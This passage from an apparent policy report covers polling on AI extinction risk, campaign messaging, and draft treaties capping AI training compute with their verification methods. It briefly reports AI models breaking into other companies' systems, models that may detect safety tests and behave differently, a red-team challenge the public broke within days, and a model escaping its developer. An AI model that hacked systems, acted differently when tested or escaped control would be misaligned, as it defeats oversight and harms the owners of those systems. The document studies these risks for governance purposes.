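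Most other polls write their own questions, so their results vary widely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A few months earlier, a poll of voters described in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction. The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the risk at 5% has good reason to be concerned but would not call extinction likely. The 73% figure therefore doesn't measure how many Americans expect AI to kill everyone.

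Poll results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same statement the next year, about 40% agreed.

### Support for slowing or banning AI

Most Americans supported a pause from the start. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which about 60% supported the six-month pause proposed in the open letter. One version of YouGov's question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. A separate survey that year, which mentioned only "some" leaders and added that others disagreed, found 51% support. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because 60% still supported the pause in another version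 of the YouGov question that also mentioned opposition.

By September 2026, more Americans wanted to slow AI down than stop it, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down, the most popular answer, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view, including 54% of Republicans.

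Polls on superintelligence need to be read more carefully, since most people have never had to think about it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published around the time it called for a ban, classed 64% of adults as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. Only 30% said nobody should ever develop it. The rest of that group would allow it once developers had confirmed it was safe and controllable, a condition that many AI executives would also say they accept. Before answering, respondents read a long description saying that AI might go from expert to superhuman within weeks.

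People in the same poll answered separate questions about several approaches, so they could support policies that contradict each other. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and larger shares supported each of at least three kinds of regulation, so some must have supported both.

A year later, the same firm found that 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). The earlier figure of 64% came from a different question and a different sample, so the two results don't show that opposition fell.

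The wording of a question can also make support for caution look nearly unanimous, because few people will say they oppose being careful. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which 80% of voters preferred a careful approach and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Still, the result suggests that mentioning China is not enough to make most voters prefer rapid progress.

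| Date | Respondents | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | US adults | Concerned about AI causing human extinction | 43% | *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* |
| July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Extinction risk from AI should be a global priority | 70% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Develop superhuman AI never, or only once it is confirmed safe | 64% | Bryson Gillette |
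| May–June 2026 | 3,008 US voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |
| Sept. 2026 | US adults | Concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Sept. 2026 | 2,140 US adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | Labow |
| Sept. 2026 | 1,000 US voters | Oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58% | Mousicos |

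Pollsters have asked much less about an international agreement. In early 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave American voters arguments for and against an international agency that could inspect large AI projects, and about three-quarters favoured the agency. Bryson Gillette's respondents put international scientific organisations among their top choices to decide how companies develop advanced AI. Neither result shows whether people would accept foreign inspectors if a rival might be cheating. A good question would mention what countries would have to give up. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey on AI regulation, does this for global problems in general by asking whether countries should cooperate "even if this reduces" their sovereignty.

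### Britain, Australia and China

In January 2025, YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI and found that 60% supported a ban on AI "smarter than humans". ControlAI was campaigning for such a ban, so it had a stake in the topic and the wording.

Australians have also become more worried about AI. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey of 3,543 people, found that 25% saw a risk of human extinction from AI within twenty years, up from 20% in 2023. The share who think AI's potential risks to society outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

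In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of Chinese respondents said products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos reaches mainly urban, educated people in China, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. People who like AI products may also want strict rules. Just after the 2023 pause letter, a Beijing research centre surveyed several hundred people in China and found that over 90% wanted safety rules for large models, though far fewer supported a pause. Finke notes that data on limiting AI are sparse in most countries, and China is the most important gap. Its leaders do not face elections, but they do pay attention to public discontent.

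### How much people care

In the poll Jain describes, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Even among the 27% who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name it. The Nuclear Freeze campaign had the same problem in 1984.

Asking people whether an issue is important gives a misleading picture, because they can call every issue important. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. In Australia, Minderoo (2026) found that 68% of adults considered AI important to them personally, but it ranked only eighth among ten technology-related issues, well behind digital privacy.

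The importance voters give an issue can change suddenly. Jain compares AI with abortion, where American opinion shifted against Republicans only after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right. By October 2026 AI had entered several election campaigns, but mainly through local disputes over data centres. Neither party has much to gain from the issue yet. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

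### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of the 2023 warnings argued that talk of extinction distracted from the harm AI was already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated what AI might do.

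The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the third and largest experiment did not reproduce this result.

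These experiments are good evidence that warnings do not make readers stop caring about present harms, at least in the short term. They did not test whether the warnings take up politicians' time and research money.

### Messages and messengers

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the strongest themes and existential risk was the weakest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose participants turned a dial as they listened. The story that worked with both liberals and conservatives began with present problems, moved on to the July break-in at Hugging Face, and mentioned catastrophe last.

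ControlAI opens with the risk of extinction and has persuaded many lawmakers to sign its statement. Its success does not contradict these tests, because a lawmaker in a meeting has time to hear a whole argument, whereas a voter may give an advertisement a few seconds. The softer messages also have a drawback, because someone persuaded by a message about jobs will probably ask for protection for workers, which would not stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

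The evidence on which messengers persuade people comes mostly from polls about trust. Bryson Gillette found in 2025 that university researchers were among the most trusted sources on AI safety, though one in five adults trusted nobody. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people may believe an executive they distrust when the warning seems to go against the company's interests. A proper test would give several groups the same warning but attribute it to a different person in each, such as Hinton, Amodei or a retired general.

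### Do radicals help moderates?

Campaigners who demand a ban sometimes argue that they make milder proposals look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this radical flank effect in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants first read about a group whose goals and tactics were each either moderate or radical. They all then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

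Radical tactics by one group, such as blocking traffic and pouring blood on meat trucks, slightly increased support for a second group, which seemed less extreme by comparison. In a climate experiment, average support for the second group rose from 69 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100.

This result offers little encouragement to people who campaign for a ban on superintelligence, because they pursue a radical goal with ordinary tactics, namely emails, books and small, peaceful protests. In the animal rights experiment, a radical goal had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group, but it greatly reduced support for the group that held it, from 4.5 to 2.5 on the researchers' scale. Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by only about one point.

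Radical tactics also have drawbacks. Willer and Feinberg worked on six other experiments, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, in which extreme protest made people identify less with the movement's cause. Simpson and colleagues also admit that their design may favour a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups one after the other. There is some evidence of a positive effect outside the laboratory. When Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked a London motorway in November 2022, surveys before and after suggested that people who became more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group.

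These findings may not fully apply to AI. Participants were already familiar with the climate and animal rights movements, whose moderates want public support. Moderate AI organisations mainly want access to officials, who may care more about whether an adviser is discreet than about how the public compares moderate and radical groups. It is also not obvious how a radical flank in Britain or America would change minds in Beijing.

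### Has the window moved?

The table shows prominent public supporters of four proposals. The 2022 column is the least certain, because a single academic's proposal is easy to miss.

| Proposal | End of 2022 | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals share information about incidents | A few security researchers | Chinese and Western scientists, who asked states to prepare jointly for emergencies | The US and Chinese governments; signatories of the Paris Call; Guterres |
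| A body that can slow development | No prominent supporter | OpenAI's leaders, in their 2023 proposal | Amodei, for an American agency; 22 civil society organisations, for national authorities |
| A limit on compute | No prominent supporter | Yudkowsky; some policy researchers | MIRI and other campaigners; no government |
| Prohibition of superintelligence | A few individuals | MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI | Hinton and Bengio; more than 70 British and 30 Canadian legislators; no government |

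Incident-sharing is now clearly inside the Overton window, since Trump and Xi have both agreed to it and neither appears to have been ridiculed for it. A body that can slow AI development is closer to the window's edge. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, said in September 2026 that America should "pump the brakes" until it had rules. Van Hollen remains in mainstream politics, but Trump opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would take the lead.

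Prohibition has gained more political acceptance in Britain than elsewhere. When legislators there proposed it, the government told them it was the wrong approach. Governments usually refuse ordinary proposals this way, and the response was very different from the laughter in the White House press room in 2023. This suggests that a British backbencher can now support a ban safely, but there is no comparable evidence for a minister.

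Limits on compute have gained the least political support, although a government would probably need them to enforce a ban. Legislators who have publicly supported a ban may therefore still reject the measures needed to make it work, as the American public did with the atomic bomb in 1945.

### What caused the change?

Factors other than the campaigns could also explain the changes in opinion and policy. AI models became visibly more capable, some of them broke into other companies' systems, and AI companies may have seen an advantage in regulation.

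The timing of the polls suggests that the models, rather than the incidents, raised general unease about AI. In Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. That poll was in March, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before the July break-in. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, the figure was 53%. The break-in did not make people more negative about AI in general, though it could still have increased their fear of extinction.

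Worry about AI also rose sharply in Australia, even though ControlAI's briefings have concentrated on Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. The spread of AI is a plausible common cause of the rise across countries, but Australians also read about the open letters, so campaigning may have contributed.

YouGov found that liberals became more worried and conservatives did not. None of the four explanations easily accounts for this, because both groups lived through the same incidents and could use the same models. Party loyalty is a likely reason, since Trump supports rapid AI development and several technology executives have allied themselves with him. If so, campaigners may owe part of their new support to dislike of Trump, and could lose it under a different president.

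Public opinion also explains little of what governments did. Public worry increased in 2025 and early 2026, while the Paris and New Delhi summits dropped the subject of catastrophe. Governments returned to it only in autumn 2026, after the break-in and the company leaders' appeals. The campaigns' influence is easier to see in legislatures. More than 100 British lawmakers signed a statement that ControlAI wrote and brought to them.

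The role of company interest is harder to judge. It might explain why executives prefer rules with a high threshold. But executives from rival companies in different positions supported slowing down, and a rule that protects the leading company should not appeal to the one in fourth place. Internal documents would be better evidence than speeches, and the lawsuit filed in San Francisco in November might eventually produce some.

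A weekly poll with fixed wording could have distinguished the effect on opinion of the 21 July break-in from that of the September resignations and essays. Most of the 2026 polls cited here were taken before both or after both.

Campaigners could measure their own influence more directly. ControlAI already emails every lawmaker, so it could choose at random whom to email first, then count how many in each group spoke publicly about the risk within six months. The trial would have to be large. Suppose 7% of lawmakers speak up anyway, roughly the share in the US Congress, and a meeting raises this to 20%, but only a quarter of those emailed agree to meet. Then only about 10% of the emailed group would speak up. Reliably detecting the difference between 7% and 10% would take more than 1,000 lawmakers in each group, so the trial would have to include several parliaments.

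## Draft agreements on AI and how compliance would be checked

No government has proposed a limit on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, but researchers have been drafting treaties to set one since 2023. That November, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published the most detailed draft two years later.

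### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody in its member countries could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ operations, because many are already public and nobody can recall them.

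These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could go on using these models, and the coalition could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medicine.

To enforce the ceiling, each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them remotely. The deadline looks unrealistic, since the draft's appendix gives two years as the expected length of the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

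The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, allow training to be spread across unmonitored sites or lead to better AI chips. If a country broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb its data centres, even if it had never signed, and other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. This last resort seems unlikely to work against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

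The two countries would also form the executive council, where each would have a veto. A surprise inspection would need the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Baruch objected to the same weakness in the UN Security Council in 1946. Blocking an inspection would at least look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other.

MIRI admits that the political will for all this does not exist and outlines gradual first steps. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. They would then tell each other about their data centres and large training runs and test inspection methods before agreeing on limits. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles one of the early measures, but neither government has publicly agreed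 to declare its data centres to the other.

### A treaty with a trigger, or a list of red lines

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, wants countries to sign a treaty now that would require them to halt unsafe AI training only once AI came close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that had happened. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the review behind this proposal, found that most earlier proposals would regulate AI trained with more than a fixed amount of compute.

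A conditional treaty is easier to sign because it requires little of governments at first. But the American and Chinese institutes might disagree about whether a model was too dangerous when their countries had the most to lose by stopping. Tests could also miss the danger if models can detect them and behave differently. And governments would have to build the inspection system before they needed it, so the treaty would save them less trouble than it seems to.

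Finke notes that an agreement on red lines, like the one campaigners asked for in 2025, might never need relaxing, because it targets the danger itself, whereas compute is only a rough proxy for it. However, nobody has yet defined dangerous abilities precisely enough to stop developers from exploiting the definition. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest testing models inside secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, but they doubt that existing chips could resist an attack by a well-resourced state.

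### Why compute, and what the arithmetic shows

AI improves mainly through more compute, better data and better algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but compute comes from chips, which take up space, use electricity and are hard to make. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

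The compute used in a training run is

compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip actually achieves. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, 16 of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ per second, so they need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴. Ten thousand need about three days. MIRI's draft gives two years for 16 chips, because it assumes a less precise kind of arithmetic that is about twice as fast, and 50% utilisation.

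The ceiling makes a big difference to how easily a country could cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the ceilings in rival proposals, which range from MIRI's 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At the same speed and utilisation, the times are:

| Number of chips | To reach 10²⁴ | To reach 10²⁵ | To reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
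| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A cheat therefore needs either a lot of chips or a lot of time. Only a huge site could exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷ within a few years, and huge sites are hard to hide. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed MIRI's ceiling in a month. The higher ceiling is therefore easier to enforce, but it permits a thousand times more training.

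Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²², and 16 chips could train it in about ten weeks. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

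This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips. But research is much harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Many ideas that do well in small experiments work poorly at large scale, though, so researchers would still need bigger clusters to learn which were worth using.

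Distributed training, in which chips in different places work on one model, is another way to cheat. Sixty-three rooms with 16 chips each would hold just over 1,000 chips. Even if slow connections cut utilisation to 10%, together they would perform 10²⁴ operations in about four months. MIRI's draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres.

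### Six ways to check

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and supply-chain tracking | Missing or smuggled chips | Who owns chips, how many and where | Records usable now; remote location checks need more secure chips |
| Satellites and power data | Large undeclared sites | Buildings and electricity use | Usable now |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether declared chips are present and switched off | Equipment and layout, perhaps military secrets | Usable now |
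| Devices that record or restrict chip use | Forbidden training on known chips | Potentially models, code and customers' data | Not ready |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Whatever the person knows | Usable now, but effectiveness unknown |
| National intelligence | Secret projects and sites | Potentially anything | Already in use |

**Registries and supply chains.** Under MIRI's draft, countries would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. The registry should work well for new chips, because few factories make them. Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. A registry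 that missed 0.05% of the world's chips would miss about 10,000, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in three days.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip signals, and the time it took to reply would show roughly how far away it was. But anyone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

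Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 H100s more easily than a smaller one, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that found every data centre above that size in its sample of satellite images but missed all four below it. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Power records are also ambiguous, because smelters and cryptocurrency mines use a lot of electricity day and night too.

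The figure of 10,000 comes from one small public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it also applies only if nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a hidden site with 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out with full confidence, though hiding one would be difficult.

**Inspections.** Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that nobody removes anything. They cannot tell by looking at a running chip whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, but they can easily tell whether it is switched off. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. That would also stop people from using AI, so it would cost far more than a pause on training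 alone.

**Devices.** Better devices would let data centres stay open. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and separate sensors that measure things like power use. A typical check would go as follows:

1. The operator keeps a log of every job its chips do.
2. The devices independently record what the chips did.
3. Inspectors run a sample of the jobs again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results with the log.
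4. They add up the time that the log does not explain. If it is too short for a forbidden training run, the operator passes.

The trusted computers are hard to provide because each side would suspect the other of tampering with them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust.

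A simpler method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that are training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a chip answering a question sends out only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors would not need to see code, but new training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective.

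*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) applies the same kind of accounting to a slowdown. AI companies would log and publish how they use their compute, and shift it away from making models more capable. In one example, the share used to improve capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while about half goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating would defeat their basic method, but argue that stricter audits could limit the error to about 6%.

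Most of this technology is not ready yet. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that states could probably get around the devices until much more research was done, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls such methods feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. He also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does, and offering asylum to their families.

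Whether insiders would expose a secret project depends on how many people know about it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A project with 200 people then has an 87% chance of being exposed within the year, while one with 20 has an 18% chance. If AI did more of the research, fewer people could report the project. A government could also choose loyal staff and threaten their families, so the real chances might be much lower.

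Governments can spy on each other without a treaty, and spying may reveal what a government has failed to declare. But spying is a hostile act, which makes it a poor way to build trust. An agency that breaks into a laboratory's network to check compliance could also steal its AI model. The agency may be unable to prove an accusation without revealing how it got the information. MIRI's draft agreement borrows a rule from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that bars members from interfering with each other's satellites and other monitoring.

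Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually have several largely independent checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. That is a good reason to combine methods, but only some of them help with secret data centres, which Scher, Koopmanschap and Barten all identify as the hardest problem. For example, a device attached to a declared chip cannot find an undeclared one.

### Three objections

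Some critics would call a treaty like MIRI's premature, because nobody knows whether training a model with 10²⁴ operations is dangerous, and a low ceiling would give up benefits already within reach. MIRI replies that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a cautious limit is safer than one set too late. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control its use as well as its training. When MIRI wrote the draft, it was not obvious to MIRI that existing AI could do much to advance superintelligence. As of late 2026, AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so inspectors would probably have to monitor existing models too. This strengthens the case for preparing early, though it does not show that 10²⁴ is the right ceiling.

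Others object that nobody could verify such an agreement. They are right for now about small hidden sites, but verification does not have to be perfect. As in the earlier two-state example, a government that expects more damage from a catastrophe needs less certainty that its rival is complying, so it could accept weaker checks. A high ceiling on compute, or a temporary shutdown of large data centres, is already much easier to check than MIRI's full plan. American and Chinese researchers are at least studying verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which Washington and Beijing can cooperate. Governments may still dislike being monitored, even if the technology works.

 

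A third objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. Two governments would control the council, could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent, and would decide who may train AI and what researchers may study. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the checks on research for political repression. MIRI answers that a company that built a controllable superintelligence would give far more power to perhaps one to ten people. That comparison persuades only those who think superintelligence is likely soon. If it is not, the surveillance would do harm and bring little benefit.

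Baker and colleagues suggest checking only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. These safeguards would protect most researchers, but MIRI's threshold of 16 chips is too low to be compatible with the first.

### How a limit would end

Most proposals concentrate on the limits and neglect how to relax them, which matters to any leader deciding whether to sign. Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing limits by whether they track the real danger, leave countries enough freedom to change their minds, are easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. He ranks the four criteria in that order.

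He examined agreements on weapons and the environment and found none with a specific test for whether it had achieved its purpose. Most set a time limit or explain how a member can leave. START I, for example, was to last 15 years, with the option of five-year extensions. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships for about 14 years, after which any member could end it with two years' notice, as Japan did.

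No condition for relaxing an AI limit meets all four criteria. A period without AI accidents would be easy to check, but it would be little evidence about the safety of more powerful models, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Approval by a council of experts might reflect the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept the council's judgement. A safety test could also mislead. Finke describes one by Zou and colleagues in which testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

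Finke therefore recommends limiting AI for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. He takes the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed on limits. Because AI moves much faster, he would impose the limits first. If members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

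A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke mainly worries that a country outside the agreement might catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He would not allow withdrawal if no outsider could build frontier AI. MIRI worries more about members that leave in order to race, so its draft requires 12 months' notice and makes them give up or disable their large clusters before leaving. These terms are safer if members obey them, but a country determined to race would have little reason to. If it kept 100,000 chips, it could pass 10²⁴ operations within seven hours of leaving.

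Finke's time limit has a similar weakness. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Keeping the agreement in force until all members agreed to end it would prevent this, but any one member could then block its end, so governments would be more reluctant to sign.

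## Why states hold back

Better inspection equipment would not be enough to produce an agreement on AI. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. A government may also refuse inspections because it expects them to be effective.

### What inspectors would learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why states so rarely let inspectors in to prove that they aren't cheating on an arms deal. Rivals that arm against each other spend a great deal of money and often end up no safer, so both would gain from a deal. People usually explain the lack of deals by each side's fear that the other will cheat, which inspections could address.

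One reason states may hold back is that inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Inspections must catch enough cheating to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather use the information than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no deal is possible.

This made-up example is based on their model. Suppose that, compared with having no deal, keeping the deal is worth 3 to a state and secretly building a new weapon is worth 10. An attempt costs 0.5 and has a 20% chance of success, so cheating gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average. The state loses the 3 if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon, or if inspectors catch it first. If they catch a share τ of unsuccessful attempts, the expected loss is 3 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), which equals the gain when τ is about 38%. For a faster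 weapon, with a 30% chance of success, τ must be about 76%. Now suppose that inspections with τ above 60% would also reveal where to strike. The two states could then agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one. This is discouraging for AI, where a cheat might succeed quickly.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this because he thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. Other countries were therefore never sure that he had disarmed, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could monitor without anyone's permission, but not armies or aircraft.

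A data centre may serve customers, military programmes and intelligence agencies with the same chips. Inspectors checking it for forbidden AI training could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Daley adds that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that finds more violations in a data centre's records can also find more secrets in them, perhaps years later, so the inspected country will hand over less. The other side then has more reason to suspect cheating and asks for more access.

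In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Daley wants monitoring equipment that reveals little else and lets the inspected country check what information has left the building, but he calls it "conjecture" that such equipment would work against a hostile state. Scher and Thiergart make the simpler suggestion of building AI data centres away from military sites. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to act before companies chose locations, and armies would have to stop sharing chips with civilian users.

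### A technology with uses everywhere

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies to find out when civilian uses get in the way of arms control. It considers two features of each technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy, which determines how many other secrets inspectors would see.

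| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: agreements with several kinds of checks | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements, checked mostly from a distance or by restricted inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

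Vaynman and Volpe place AI in what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart and the technology is used throughout the economy. Military and civilian AI may differ only in their code, and countries will not show each other code that is used so widely.

Their conclusion, however, is about limits on military AI. A ceiling on the compute used in training would apply whatever the model was for, so inspectors would not have to work out its purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants solved the same problem for uranium by treating any national mine as a violation. A ceiling would make AI more like warships, which states have managed to limit. But inspectors would still have to tell training from ordinary use, which they cannot yet do easily.

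Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done, which rules this out as protection against a catastrophe. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. This might stop armies from misreading each other, but it would not help with a civilian model that escaped from its developer.

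### How far ahead is the United States?

Finke puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the performance gap had shrunk to around 3%, the smallest on record. These figures may be compatible. For example, if the best score on a test rises five points a year, a three-point lead amounts to about seven months.

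The gap also depends on the task. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July, is probably China's most capable model (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 2026). Moonshot says it is comparable to the best American models, but the British and American governments' testing institutes found it significantly weaker than the leading models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) projects that export controls and other pressures could widen the gap again, to as much as nine months.

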